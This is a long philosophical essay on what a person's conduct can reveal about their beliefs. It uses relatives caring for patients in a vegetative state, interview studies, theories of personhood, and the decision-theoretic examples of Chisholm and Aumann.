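# Inferring sophisticated beliefs from behaviour: what conduct can and cannot show

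## Beliefs, behaviour and the example of relatives at the bedside

People infer one another's beliefs mostly from behaviour. When a man runs down a railway platform, we can tell without asking that he believes the train has not left yet. The inference is less secure when the belief is sophisticated, meaning that it is a general conceptual claim, such as one about what makes something a person. People also infer beliefs from behaviour in animals and, increasingly, in AI systems.

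A son visits his mother most afternoons. For three years she has been in a vegetative state, a condition after brain injury in which a patient has periods of wakefulness but shows no sign of awareness. He washes her, brushes her hair and tells her about her grandchildren. We might infer that he believes she is still a person, or that he holds a theory on which she is one. Each inference is an attribution, a claim that a person, animal or system has a given belief. But other attributions would also explain what he does. He might think she can hear him, or he might have promised his father to look after her. Different beliefs, or sets of beliefs and motives, that would each explain the same conduct are rival attributions.

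### Treating, believing and holding a theory

Three claims about the son are easy to run together:

- he treats his mother as a person;
- he believes that she is a person;
- he holds a theory of personhood, which is a general view of what makes something a person and of when a person ceases to exist.

Watching a relative at the bedside shows only how he treats the patient, not what he believes about her. According to Playford and Playford's *What am I?*, hospitals expect staff to use the name of a patient with a severe brain injury, keep her clean and properly dressed, brush her hair, and talk to her rather than over her. The paper describes this as treating her as a person. But staff do these things because the ward requires them, and a nurse who privately thinks the person died three years ago can brush her hair just as gently.

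People can also believe that a patient is a person without showing it in their behaviour. *Consciousness and Personhood in Medical Care* (Blain-Moraes, Racine and Mashour, 2018) reports that operating theatre staff typically refer to an anaesthetised patient by a pronoun or a stand-in word rather than by name. Presumably few surgeons believe that a patient under anaesthesia is no longer a person.

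A relative can treat a patient as a person on principle without having a settled view about whether she is conscious. Families regularly ask Hawkins, a palliative-care specialist, whether the patient can hear them. In *Can she hear me?* (2026), she recommends what Matthew Braddock calls "precautionary personhood", which means assuming that a patient is conscious when nobody can be sure, because denying personhood to a conscious patient would be the worse mistake.

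Even if he does believe she is a person, he may not have a theory of personhood. His belief is about one woman, and a theory would also have to cover newborn babies, chimpanzees, strangers with advanced dementia and any intelligent aliens. He could have a tacit theory, which guides his judgments although he cannot state it, but one judgment about one patient is very little evidence from which to infer one.

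### How often bedside diagnosis misses awareness

According to *Are the irreversibly comatose still here?*, whether a comatose patient still exists as a person depends on which functions her brain has lost and on what it takes for a person to go on existing. Medical evidence can establish only which functions are lost. The same is true for a vegetative patient, so the son can disagree with his mother's doctors about her brain without disagreeing with anyone about when a person stops existing. He may think the doctors have missed something, and it matters how reasonable that belief would be.

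Britain's Royal College of Physicians, in its 2020 guidelines on prolonged disorders of consciousness, defines the vegetative state as wakefulness without awareness. The patient has sleep–wake cycles and moves reflexively and spontaneously, but her behaviour shows no evidence that she is aware of herself or her surroundings. A patient in a minimally conscious state shows slight and inconsistent but reproducible signs of awareness. No single sign or laboratory test detects awareness, so clinicians have to infer it from a range of behaviours. The vegetative diagnosis therefore rests entirely on the lack of purposeful responses, and *Questioning the dichotomy between vegetative state and minimally conscious state* attributes its high error rate to this reliance on negative evidence.

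The most quoted error rate for diagnoses of the vegetative state, about 40 per cent, comes largely from Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2009). Their paper, *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state*, compared the medical staff's consensus on 103 patients with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, a standard set of bedside tests. Of the patients whom staff considered vegetative, 41 per cent turned out to be minimally conscious. Wade, in *How often is the diagnosis of the permanent vegetative state incorrect?*, pooled five studies of this kind and found that 80 of 236 patients, or 34 per cent, had been reclassified.

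Wade nevertheless thinks the 40 per cent figure is misleading. Many patients were still recovering, hardly anyone had looked for errors in the opposite direction, and most reclassified patients had crossed an artificial line on a spectrum with little change in their behaviour. Patients who seemed vegetative but had good awareness were rare, and usually had brain stem damage that largely spared the thalamus and cortex.

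A newer study shows how much the diagnosis depends on the testing. In *The misdiagnosis of prolonged disorders of consciousness by a clinical consensus*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2020) tested 89 patients whom clinicians had judged vegetative. One round of the standard scale found 22 of them (24.7 per cent) minimally conscious, and at least five rounds within a week raised the number to 34 (38.2 per cent). The team kept each patient's best result, so repeating the test could raise the number but not lower it. In 26 of the 34, the signs of awareness included visual ones, and Wade denies that following something with the eyes is valid evidence of awareness.

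All these studies check one bedside judgment against another. Brain imaging can detect patients who understand a request but cannot move, which neurologists call cognitive motor dissociation. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of it so far. Teams at six centres asked patients to imagine, for example, playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, and looked for the matching brain activity with functional MRI, EEG (electrodes on the scalp), or both. Of 241 patients who gave no visible response to commands, 60 (one in four) responded on one of these tests. Hawkins applies "up to 1 in 4" to vegetative patients, but the 241 included people with some signs of awareness. Of the 140 in a coma or vegetative state, 28 responded, or one in five.

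That finding is hard to reconcile with Wade's reassurance that serious error is rare, since a patient who imagines tennis on request for minutes at a time has presumably understood the request. The five studies that Wade pooled could not have found such patients. However, Bodien and colleagues used a convenience sample, and the rate ranged from 2 per cent at one site to 45 per cent at another, so one in five cannot serve as an estimate for vegetative patients in general. *Updates in Management of Acute Disorders of Consciousness After Traumatic Injury* gives a rate of 15 to 25 per cent for disorders of consciousness as a group.

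The lack of a response on a brain test is also weak evidence that a patient is unaware. Of 112 patients who followed commands at the bedside, 69 showed no response on the brain tests. In *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, du Bois, Korik and colleagues (2026) report that the British guidelines still favour behavioural assessment, while the American and European neurology academies see a supplementary role for brain tests under specific conditions.

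The cause of the mother's injury matters a lot. Among the 241 unresponsive patients, 39 of the 108 with traumatic injuries showed hidden responses, compared with 4 of the 45 whose brains had lost oxygen, for instance in a cardiac arrest. If she was in a car crash, her son has some reason to think that she may understand him.

### Four theories of personhood

If she really is unaware, whether she is still a person depends on what persons are. There are four main kinds of answer to that question.

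- On the psychological theory, a person is anything with certain mental abilities, such as abstract thought, a sense of self, the capacity for pain and pleasure, and goals. Someone who loses those abilities for good stops being a person, even if her body lives on.
- On the biological theory, a human person is a living human organism. She ceases to exist when the organism dies, and loss of awareness alone does not end her.
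- On the relational theory, personhood is a standing that people confer on one another within their relationships. It lasts as long as others go on conferring it, whatever has happened to the brain.
- On the soul-based theory, what makes someone a person is an immaterial soul. She remains in this life until the soul leaves the body, which most believers place at death.

Playford and Playford call the psychological theory "personism" and argue against it. Newborn babies have less developed cognitive abilities than adult chimpanzees, so they seem to rank with animals under the theory. If its defenders require only the ability to feel pleasure and pain, dogs become persons, and it would be right to save two dogs from a fire rather than one baby.

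They prefer an Aristotelian view, which is close to the biological theory but adds rationality, understood as an inborn potential that a brain injury blocks but does not remove. The obvious objection is that, on their account, an animal made rational by technology would be a new creature, so a human made non-rational by injury should be one too. They answer that the injury damages the patient, while the technology only changes the animal, and they concede that the line between damage and change is often hard to draw.

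The relational theory has the odder consequence that someone's status can change when other people revise their criteria, even if the patient herself does not change. Blain-Moraes and colleagues, who take their definition from Tom Kitwood's work on dementia, point this out. On this theory, the son's washing and talking may be part of what keeps his mother a person. They also report hospital research in which families saw such patients as whole persons, but that finding does not show which theory, if any, the families had in mind.

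Three of the four theories count an unaware but living mother as a person, at least while her family stands by her, so the son's care cannot show which theory he holds. At most, it is evidence that he does not hold the psychological theory. It is not even evidence of that if he thinks she is following his stories, because the psychological theory would then count her as a person too.

### What it takes to have a belief

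Philosophers give three main accounts of what would make it true that the son believes his mother is a person, and these accounts differ on how behaviour is relevant to whether he has that belief.

Many philosophers, most famously Jerry Fodor, take a belief to be an inner representation. On this view, the son has a state in his head with the content "my mother is a person", and he draws on it when he reasons and decides. That state causes his visits, but other causes can produce the same behaviour, so two sons could behave alike all their lives and believe different things. Evidence about what the son believes includes his conduct and his words, but also which inferences come easily to him and, in principle, how his brain stores information.

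The dispositional account, which owes much to Gilbert Ryle, explains belief without the hidden state. To believe that she is a person is to be disposed to act and speak (and on broader versions to feel and reason) as people with that belief do. What he would do counts as much as what he does, so it matters whether he would be upset to hear a nurse discuss her as if she were not in the room, or would feel that he had already lost her if a doctor proposed to stop tube feeding. Three years of quiet afternoons show only a narrow range of these dispositions. If he has about half of the relevant dispositions, he is somewhere between believing and not believing.

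Interpretationism, defended most prominently by Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, holds that to have a belief is to behave in ways well explained by ascribing that belief to a rational agent. Some philosophers now apply this test to language models. On this view, the evidence for a person's beliefs is the whole pattern of their behaviour, including speech. An interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together, because a relative's belief that a patient can hear him explains his visit only if he also wants to talk to her. If one interpretation fits the whole pattern better than any other, interpretationism implies that no discovery about the relative's brain could show it to be wrong.

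On any of these accounts, the man on the platform believes that his train is still there. The son is a harder case, because when the evidence doesn't settle what he believes, the accounts can differ on what is missing.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

When an observer cannot choose between two attributions, the reason may be underdetermination or indeterminacy. Underdetermination means that the evidence at hand fits more than one hypothesis, though one of them may be true. Indeterminacy means that no fact would make one attribution right and its rivals wrong.

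Suppose the observer knows only about the visits. The son may think that his mother hears him, or he may think that she hears nothing and come because of the promise to his father. The visits fit both explanations, so they underdetermine what he believes. There is very likely a fact about which of these he believes, and it would show in his other behaviour. To find out, the observer needs more evidence, such as whether he steps into the corridor to discuss her prognosis or how he takes the news of a scan.

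Suppose the observer has all of that. The son accepts that his mother is unaware but still believes that she is a person. He might believe this because her body is alive or because she still has her place in the family. Both are true of her, so nothing about her has ever made him choose between them. The biological and relational theories give different answers about a living, unaware patient whom nobody visits or remembers. Suppose also that he has never considered such a patient, that nothing in his mind or habits inclines him to either answer, and that his answer would depend on how someone put the question. Then there is nothing for further evidence to uncover. He still believes that his mother is a person, but it is indeterminate whether he believes it on biological or relational grounds.

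Someone who takes beliefs to be inner representations can resist that last step. Either the son has one of the theories stored in his head or he has neither, and if he has neither, both attributions are false, which is still a definite result. Dispositionalists and interpretationists have more room for indeterminacy, because on their accounts a belief is nothing more than the dispositions or the pattern, and these may not settle a question the son has never faced. An observer who cannot decide between the theories cannot tell from this whether the son's belief is definite but hidden or indeterminate, since he would be stuck in both cases.

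## Which beliefs fit the way relatives treat a patient

Researchers have interviewed dozens of people in the position of the fictional son at the bedside. Relatives who give much the same care disagree about whether the patient is still there as a person.

### The interview studies

*Death, treatment decisions and the permanent vegetative state* (Holland, Kitzinger and Kitzinger, 2014) draws on the larger set of interviews, more than fifty conducted in Britain with relatives of people with severe brain injuries. Celia and Jenny Kitzinger, who have a severely brain-injured sister, worked from a list of topics but let the conversation develop, then coded the transcripts by theme. Some patients were minimally conscious or had an uncertain diagnosis, so the paper concentrates on relatives who accepted that the patient was in a permanent vegetative state, from which awareness is extremely unlikely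 to return. These relatives struggled to say whether they thought of the patient as alive or dead.

*Interpreting chronic disorders of consciousness* (Edgar, Kitzinger and Kitzinger, 2014) compares how families and doctors interpret a patient's movements, using 51 interviews that the Kitzingers' team began in 2010. The two papers almost certainly share material, so neither independently confirms the other.

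The Italian study is smaller and much more recent. Testoni, Rigo and colleagues (2026), in *Ambiguous loss in family caregivers of patients in a permanent vegetative state*, interviewed 13 caregivers in north-east Italy, seven women and six men, between June and September 2024. Each had cared for a close relative for at least six months. The Zoom interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The team recruited some participants through others, and judged after the tenth interview that few new themes were coming up.

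The researchers learned about the care from what relatives told them, in many cases after the patient had died, and did not watch the relatives at the bedside. The papers also give no count of how many relatives held each view, and Holland and colleagues chose their extracts to support an account of death that Holland had already published. So the interviews can establish that a certain combination of care and belief occurs, which shows which rival attributions fit real people, but they can't establish how common that combination is.

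### Tim and S.R.

Tim's mother was in a vegetative state for more than three years after a car crash, and she had died by the time of his interview. When the interviewer asked whether he had in effect lost her in the accident, he agreed and said it was more comforting to think of it like that. He did not believe she was "really there anymore", but he and everyone else involved treated her with dignity and tried to look after her, "just in case I was wrong".

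S.R., one of the Italian caregivers, dressed her husband, changed him and combed his hair because she wanted him to be as beautiful as possible. She said, "I believed he could hear me."

Tim does not list what he did for his mother, so the comparison is rough. But a visitor to either room would have seen a relative looking after an unresponsive patient with respect. A visitor who inferred that the relative believed the patient was still there would have been right about S.R. and wrong about Tim.

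Neither belief was quite as firm as this suggests. Tim admitted that he had "latched onto" the idea that his mother was gone because it comforted him. S.R. mentioned hope along with belief, and said that she refused to think it was not him anymore. Testoni and colleagues interpret continuous care as a way of avoiding the awareness of loss. If that is true of S.R., her care may have sustained her belief, and an observer who treats the belief as the cause of the care would have cause and effect reversed.

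Some of Tim's other attitudes did match his belief. He was comfortable with the idea of withdrawing his mother's nutrition because, he said, he didn't believe she was there. Someone who knew only how he behaved on an ordinary afternoon could not have guessed this.

Staying away is ambiguous too. G.B., another of the Italian caregivers, lost the will to visit his sister because talking to her had become like talking to a plant, as one would expect of somebody who thinks the person has gone. But M.B. also struggled to visit a father in the last three years of his life, despite being unable to accept that he was gone. M.B.'s mother and sister already thought of him as though he were dead.

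### Six explanations of the same care

The table lists six rival explanations of why a relative washes, dresses and talks to an apparently unaware patient, along with the motive behind each. The last column gives the theories of personhood that the relative could hold under each explanation.

| What the relative thinks | Motive that would lead to care | Compatible theories of personhood |
|---|---|---|
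| The person is present and aware | Wanting her to feel comforted and less alone | All four |
| The person is present though unaware | Wanting to do right by her even if she never notices | Biological, relational or soul-based |
| The person is gone, but might not be | Wanting to avoid neglecting someone who is there after all | Any, depending on what the doubt is about |
| The person is gone, but her past wishes or her body deserve respect | Loyalty to the person she was | Psychological, or soul-based if the soul has already left |
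| Nothing in particular; care expresses love or follows custom | Affection, habit, or a sense of what families do | Any, or none |
| No settled view | Any of the motives above, perhaps changing from day to day | None in particular |

S.R., C.B. and R.S. all belong in the first row. C.B. felt the patient squeeze her hand and thought the squeeze changed with what she was telling him, although staff told her it was an instinct. R.S. spent 45 minutes at a time massaging her husband's feet and trying to move his rigid arms, and was sure his face showed he disliked it. Everyone told her the grimaces were part of the vegetative state. Bedside diagnosis often misses awareness, so both women may have been right, though a squeeze or a grimace can also be a reflex. Their disagreement with the staff was about what the patient could feel or understand, and it doesn't show what they thought a person was.

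The second row matters most for inferring a theory of personhood from care, because a relative in this row has to reject the psychological theory. It is also the row with the least clear example in the interviews. Tania, whose son Charlie had been vegetative for almost nine years, accepted the diagnosis. She resented that people asked after her other son but very rarely after Charlie, and thought, "He's still alive!" This comes close to rejecting the psychological theory, but someone can believe that Charlie is alive without counting him as a person. In the interviews that Edgar and colleagues analysed, a wife protested that her husband was a person and not "a lump of meat". Her reasons were that he had a future, and a wife, children and grandchildren who needed him. The family ties suggest the relational theory. The mention of a future suggests that she expected him to recover, and someone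 who expects recovery can call a patient a person without having any view about patients who will never recover.

Tim is the obvious case for the third row, but his hedge could rest on either of two doubts. He might have been wrong about his mother's brain, in which case she was aware after all, or about what it takes for a person to still be there, in which case she was present though unaware. A small chance of either could justify treating her well, and his words fit both. Other relatives are clearer about what they are unsure of. HEXI's *Impact of visiting*, a page from an Oxford collection of people's accounts of illness, has transcripts from families of vegetative and minimally conscious patients. Nik bought her father comedy DVDs so that he could have a laugh in his head if he could hear them. Helen found herself talking to her brother-in-law as if he were a naughty two-year-old, and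 half wanted somebody to confirm that he could not hear. Mark avoided discussing the same man's house and business in front of him, in case he was aware and would worry. All three were hedging about awareness, and nothing they said suggests doubt about what it takes for a person to still be there.

For the fourth row, Edgar and colleagues report that a patient's relatives plucked her facial hair because "she would have been horrified" to sit there with it. This reason concerns the standards she had before her injury, and relatives could act on it whether or not they thought she was still there. They also mentioned that many friends were still visiting her, which is a different kind of reason. Edgar and colleagues nevertheless present such grooming as part of an interaction grounded in a sense of the patient's continuing personhood, "or at least allowing for that possibility". With that qualification,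 the description also fits Tim, who allowed for the possibility that his mother was still a person even though he thought she was gone.

Emma, another of the relatives on the HEXI page, fits the fifth row well. Her relationship with her mother had been difficult. For three years she visited her in a care home, chatted to her and told her off, which she liked being able to do because her mother did not answer back. She found it almost cathartic to buy clothes her mother would have liked. When she tried to explain why she kept going back, she called it unconditional love. Talking did Emma good whether or not her mother heard, so it isn't evidence that she thought her mother could hear.

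However, Emma kept asking whether her mother could hear, and kept answering that she didn't know, which puts her in the sixth row as well. The rows can overlap in this way because knowing that a relative acts from love doesn't rule out any belief in the table.

Brian looks like an even better example of someone without a settled view. He told the Kitzingers in quick succession that his brother Aaron was already dead, that he was not dead, and that he, Brian, would be heartbroken if Aaron died. Whether these statements conflict depends largely on how literally he meant "dead". But at one point he compared Aaron with friends who had died, and said that Aaron was alive but hadn't got a life to live. That is a coherent position, on which a body can go on living after the life that mattered has ended. Brian may have held this view all along without having the words for it, which would make it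 something like a tacit theory. Or he may have arrived at the distinction because the interviewer kept him talking.

### Arguments from care to what persons are

Some philosophers use the way people treat unaware patients as evidence about what persons are. If they are right, the son's care is evidence about whether his mother is a person, even though it does not settle what he believes.

Marya Schechtman's person life view is the most ambitious of these accounts. Bělohrad (2014), in *On Schechtman's Person Life View*, outlines and criticises it. On this view, a person is whatever leads a characteristic kind of life, and such a life has three strands:

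- the development of someone's body and mind, from infancy through adult reflection to any decline in old age;
- her dealings with other people, at home, at school and among friends;
- the social and cultural arrangements, such as laws and schools, that make the first two possible and give someone a place among persons.

No single strand is necessary or sufficient. A vegetative patient has lost most of the first strand, but Schechtman points out that such a patient usually has a name, wears clothes and lies in a bed with sheets. Visitors talk to her and play her favourite music, and she may have health insurance. Schechtman concludes that the patient is still living the life of a person, although in a purely passive way.

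Schechtman took part of her inspiration from Hilde Lindemann, who reaches the opposite conclusion about vegetative patients. In *What Child Is This?*, Lindemann writes about her sister Carla, who was born with severe hydrocephaly (fluid that builds up in the brain) and died at eighteen months. Carla could not sit up, grasp things or swallow. She failed nearly every test of personhood that philosophers have proposed, since most require abilities such as rational reflection or self-awareness. Lindemann argues that the family nevertheless held Carla in personhood by giving her an identity through the stories they told about her and the way they treated her.

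On Lindemann's account, being treated as a person is not enough to make someone a person. The family also fed their cat, played with him and told stories about him, and he could do far more than Carla, but he did not share a human form of life. Personhood requires mental states, a human body that expresses them, and other people who recognise and respond to what it expresses. Carla could fix her attention on someone and take comfort, which Lindemann thinks was just enough. A patient in a vegetative state has no mental states to express, so an attempt to hold her in personhood "misfires". Other people still owe her dignity, mainly because of her connection with the person she used to be.

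Lindemann's account seems to give the wrong result for patients with the kind of hidden awareness that brain scans have found. She denies that a late-term fetus is a person, even though it probably has sensations, because nobody can see it and respond to it (she makes a partial exception for the pregnant woman). A patient who understands every word but cannot move also has a mind that nobody at the bedside can recognise. By the same reasoning, her family could not hold her in personhood until somebody scanned her brain.

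Lindemann's contrast between Carla and a vegetative patient also depends on a fact about the patient that the family's behaviour does not show. Carla's parents cared for her at home, and S.R. combed her husband's hair. Relatives can behave in exactly the same way whether the practice succeeds or misfires.

An essay in the online journal Public Discourse argues more directly from carers' experience. It argues against what it calls the "No Benefit" view, that care cannot benefit a patient who will never again be able to pursue human goods, and that death cannot harm her. According to the essay, carers want to spare the patient a future in which others ignore, mock or starve her, and they recognise that such a future would be bad for her. Few people would deny that it is bad to dress a permanently unconscious patient as a clown or use him as a doorstop. The essay infers that the respect and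 company such treatment would destroy are good for him.

The step from "bad" to "bad for him" is doubtful. Using a corpse as a doorstop would also be wrong, but most people who think so don't think the corpse would be worse off. So the example shows that we have a reason not to treat the patient this way, but not whether that reason is his welfare, the wishes he once had or what we owe his family.

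What relatives say about a patient's good also counts partly for and partly against the essay's argument. Every relative in Holland and colleagues' study who accepted the diagnosis said at some point that they wanted the situation to end in the patient's death. Tania hoped that Charlie would find peace. These wishes suggest that the relatives thought something could still be good for the patient, as the essay maintains. But the good they had in mind was death, which the essay sets out to show would be a harm. Tim, who thought his mother was no longer there, said that keeping her body going for another twenty years would not serve her best interests.

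### The dead as a test case

Any argument that someone is a person because of how others treat her has to account for the dead, whom people treat in many of the same ways as the living. Bělohrad raises this objection to Schechtman. When a mother dies, her family still treat her as more than a body. They wash and dress her, choose her coffin and try to follow her wishes. Later they may tell her the family news at her grave, or tell a younger brother that she wouldn't have liked him to drop out of university. Two of Schechtman's three strands therefore continue after death, although in weaker form: the interactions, and the institutions that support them, such as lawyers and funeral homes.

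Bělohrad thinks these relationships differ only in degree from the ones families have with vegetative patients. He concedes that burial or cremation might look like a sharper break, but even then nobody else takes the dead woman's place. If the two remaining strands are enough to make a vegetative patient a person, he argues, a person can survive her cremation and then gradually stop existing as her friends forget her. He thinks no one would accept this, and concludes that we can go on caring about people after they have stopped existing.

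The philosopher Patrick Stokes, who holds that the dead are still persons, accepts most of this. He draws the same consequence from Schechtman's view and counts it in the view's favour, because people do behave as though they had obligations to the dead.

Stokes is right about the behaviour, but it has other explanations, which are more familiar when the person is dead. Suppose the son did promise his father to look after his mother, and his father has since died. The son's visits then keep a promise to a dead man, and hardly anyone would infer from them that he thinks his father still exists. We would say he is loyal or takes promises seriously, and the same could explain the way he treats his mother. People also talk at gravesides without supposing that anyone hears them, so talking to a patient is not good evidence that the visitor thinks the patient hears.

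The *Public Discourse* essay argues that putting flowers on a grave is an act of remembrance, while bringing them to an unconscious wife's room is an act of love within a marriage that still exists. It also argues that feeding a patient is quite unlike leaving a piece of cake on a grave. Food does keep the patient alive and does nothing for the dead, but the contrast between the two gifts of flowers depends entirely on what the visitor has in mind. A widower can bring his wife's favourite flowers to her grave out of love, and a husband can bring them to a hospital room in memory of a woman he thinks has gone. Families in Mexico and China do leave food for the dead. Some of them believe that the dead receive it, and others do it because their parents did.

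Lindemann's account avoids counting the dead as persons because it requires mental states, which the dead lack. But the same requirement excludes vegetative patients, so her account can support the conclusion that the son's mother is still a person only if the mother has some awareness left.

Schechtman and Lindemann are making claims about what persons are, not about what carers believe. A banknote is money because people accept it as payment, and a shopper who spends one helps keep it money without having any theory of money. Similarly, if Schechtman is right, a nurse who thinks the patient is gone helps keep her a person by using her name, and so does the clerk who processes her insurance. Tim would have spent three years helping to keep his mother a person while believing that she was no longer there.

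The interview researchers come close to making this mistake too. Testoni and colleagues describe families who massage limbs and style hair as helping to construct "embodied personhood". Edgar and colleagues write that relatives' actions constitute the patient as a continuing person. These may be defensible as claims about what care achieves, but they go beyond the quotations if they are read as reports of what relatives think. S.R. said that she believed her husband could hear her and that she still had some hope. She did not say that her combing made him a person, and she might well have found the suggestion insulting, since it implies that he would stop being a person if she stopped.

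Even a whole society's practices can't settle what its members believe about persons, though the evidence is plentiful and written into public law. Schechtman holds that fetuses are persons, and takes most societies' strict legal codes on abortion as a sign that people see them that way. Bělohrad replies that many of these rules apply only after a certain stage of pregnancy, which suggests that people do not regard earlier fetuses as persons. Many countries also have strict rules about how farmers may kill animals, and nobody infers that people there regard pigs as persons.

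### An attitude towards a soul

Everything so far has assumed that it makes sense to ask what opinion a relative has about the patient, even if he sometimes has none. Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that our ordinary dealings with other people involve such opinions. "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul," he wrote in *Philosophical Investigations*, and he denied being of the opinion that the man has one. The remark comes from a passage about how we respond to the thoughts and feelings we see in people's faces and movements, and by "soul" he did not mean the immaterial thing of the soul-based theory.

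Lindemann discusses the philosopher Carl Elliott's reading of the remark. Elliott holds that treating someone as a person means taking up a stance towards her, which does not involve knowing that she is a person. The stance includes recognising that she has rights and taking for granted that she wears clothes, has a name and is a "who" instead of a "what". We learn it so early that it becomes habitual. Lindemann's own family fits this description. She writes that if anyone had asked them whether Carla was a person, they would have said "Of course" and pitied the questioner for being a philosopher.

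Applying this to the son could add a seventh row to the table. In this explanation, he treats his mother as he always has and has never formed an opinion about whether she is a person, just as he has never formed one about his wife or the man who sells him his newspaper. This resembles the explanation from custom, except that the habit shapes how he sees her as well as what he does for her. It is an empirical claim about him, and it would be false if he had spent sleepless nights wondering whether she is still there.

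Wittgenstein's remark can also be read as rejecting the whole question. On that reading, it is a mistake to ask which belief lies behind the care, because treating people as people was never based on a belief, and every row that supplies one misdescribes the care.

This is plausible about the newspaper seller but much less so about a vegetative patient. Lindemann accepts Wittgenstein's point for ordinary cases, but she argues that it does make sense to ask whether someone in a persistent vegetative state is a person, because the concept gets harder to apply the further we get from ordinary cases. She also complains that Elliott's account amounts to "This is simply what we do", which doesn't help when we have no single settled practice. The interviews support her. Jade told the Kitzingers that her relative Colin was not in his body anymore, and wondered whether what was left was even an existence.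 Even S.R., whose care looks most like unbroken habit, had to reject the thought that her husband was no longer himself, so the thought must have occurred to her.

So the remark is better treated as another rival explanation than as a reason to drop the question. How much it differs from the other rivals depends on what a belief is. If beliefs are inner representations, a relative could have the attitude without any stored sentence saying that the patient is a person, and the two explanations would describe different minds. For a dispositionalist, they differ less. A man who uses his mother's name, talks to her, minds when others talk over her and would answer "Of course" if asked whether she is a person has most of the dispositions that make up the belief, even if he has never thought about it.

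Tim's case is difficult for anyone who would close the gap between belief and conduct completely. He had thought about it and concluded that his mother was no longer there, but he still treated her with the respect he would have owed her if she had been.

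## Why an action does not reveal the belief behind it

Tim looked after his mother while believing that she was no longer there, because he wanted to avoid neglecting her if he was mistaken. People always act on their beliefs and desires together. A woman who expects rain takes in her washing if she wants it dry, and leaves it out if she wants it rinsed. If we see her leave it out, we can't conclude that she expects a dry afternoon unless we know what she wants. But we usually learn what people want by watching what they do and making assumptions about what they believe. Philosophers call this mutual dependence belief-desire holism. It means that almost any action is consistent with almost any belief, given the right desires.

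### Chisholm's aunt at the station

In the 1950s this was an objection to behaviourism, the attempt to define mental states by the behaviour that goes with them. Peter Geach argued against Ryle in 1957 that no behaviour is characteristic of a belief until we take account of what the believer wants. Chisholm's *Perceiving*, published the same year, showed what happens when a behaviourist tries to write out the definition.

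He chose expectation because he thought it was the behaviourist's best hope. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. The behaviourist might say that Jones is in a bodily state that meeting her would satisfy, or that failing to meet her would upset. But Jones might meet his aunt and take her for someone else, or meet a stranger and take her for his aunt. He might meet her at the station while believing he is at the bus terminal, and be surprised to see her. He might not care whether she comes, or he might prefer to do something else. To exclude these cases, the behaviourist has to add that Jones recognises his aunt, knows where he is, is looking for her and has no stronger desire. Each addition mentions another mental state, so the behaviourist never defines expectation by behaviour alone.

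R. B. Braithwaite had tried to allow for desires from the start. He held, roughly, that a man believes something if he acts in ways that would tend to satisfy his desires if it were true, and would not if it were false. Chisholm replied with the example of people who have gone over Niagara Falls wanting to survive and correctly believing that the water at the bottom is deep. Even though their belief was true, going over the falls did not tend to satisfy their desire to survive.

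Many philosophers have since accepted this circularity and defined beliefs and desires together, by their places in a network of causes and effects. That may make the definition workable, but it doesn't help an observer identify any one of the son's beliefs, because his behaviour tests only a combination of beliefs and desires.

### Caring for someone who is probably gone

Simple arithmetic shows how little a relative has to believe in order to care for a patient. Let *p* be the chance, as the relative sees it, that the person is still present. Let *b* be the value he places on care if she is, and *c* what the care costs him in time, effort and distress. If care achieves nothing unless she is present, it is worth giving when

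*p* × *b* > *c*.

Suppose *b* is 100 and *c* is 2 (only the ratio matters). A relative who is 95 per cent sure that she is gone puts *p* at 0.05, so care has an expected value of 5, well above its cost. He would stop only if he became more than 98 per cent sure. For a relative who has no doubt that she is present, the expected value is 100. The two men hold nearly opposite beliefs about whether she is present, but both brush her hair.

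The threshold depends on the stakes. If *b* were 10, a relative would visit only if he thought the chance that she was there was above one in five. If visits were so painful that *c* was 150, he would stay away even if he were certain she was there. This may be why M.B., who could not accept that their father was gone, struggled to visit him.

Even the 2 per cent threshold depends on the assumption that care is pointless if she is gone. Emma found it cathartic to talk to her mother whether or not her mother heard. If care is worth *v* to the relative when the person is gone, the condition becomes

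*p* × *b* + (1 − *p*) × *v* > *c*.

With *v* at 3 and the other figures as before, he cares for her at every value of *p*, including zero. So his daily care for her can't show that he thinks there is even a small chance she is present.

Finding out when the relative gives up would not settle what he believes either. Suppose that *v* is zero after all, that the care home keeps moving further away, and that he stops visiting when the cost reaches 5. The observer then knows that *p* × *b* is about 5, but *p* could be 0.05 with *b* at 100, 0.5 with *b* at 10, or 1 with *b* at 5. The relative may be nearly sure that she is gone and care enormously about the small chance that she isn't, or he may be sure that she is present and not think a visit does her much good.

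Relatives don't actually do this calculation, and some would refuse to weigh seeing their mother against the journey. Someone who regards the visits as an absolute duty has no threshold, since he would go whatever the value of *p*, so his visits carry even less information about it.

### Aumann's letter to Savage

Since care gives only the product of *p* and *b*, the obvious remedy is to use a reward whose value we already know, and decision theorists have used money. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than if a coin lands heads presumably thinks rain is more likely than not. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this approach, and Leonard Savage gave it its standard mathematical form in 1954. Baccelli (2015) explains in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that a bet is a minimal kind of action, because a bettor tries only to benefit from the way he thinks the world will go,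 not to change it.

Inferring a person's beliefs from his bets works only if the prize is worth the same to him whichever outcome occurs. *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987, describes a case where this condition fails. Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. If she dies, money will mean much less to him.

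To see how this affects his bets, suppose he is 50 per cent confident that she will live, and that a $100 prize is worth 1 to him if she lives and 0.25 if she dies. The table compares him with a man who is 80 per cent confident that she will live and values the prize at 1 either way.

| $100 if... | Value to Mr Smith | Value to the confident man |
|---|---|---|
| she survives | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
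| a fair coin lands heads | 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.3125 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| she dies | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |

Mr Smith prefers to bet on his wife's survival rather than on the coin, although he thinks they are equally likely. Every figure in the right-hand column is 1.6 times the figure beside it, so the two men rank the bets in the same order, and they would also agree about any other bets on the operation. An observer who assumes that $100 is worth the same to Mr Smith whether or not his wife survives will conclude that he is 80 per cent confident she will. This error matters if, as Baccelli imagines, Mr Smith is a surgeon and his wife wants his expert opinion before she agrees to the operation.

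### Why the problem is general

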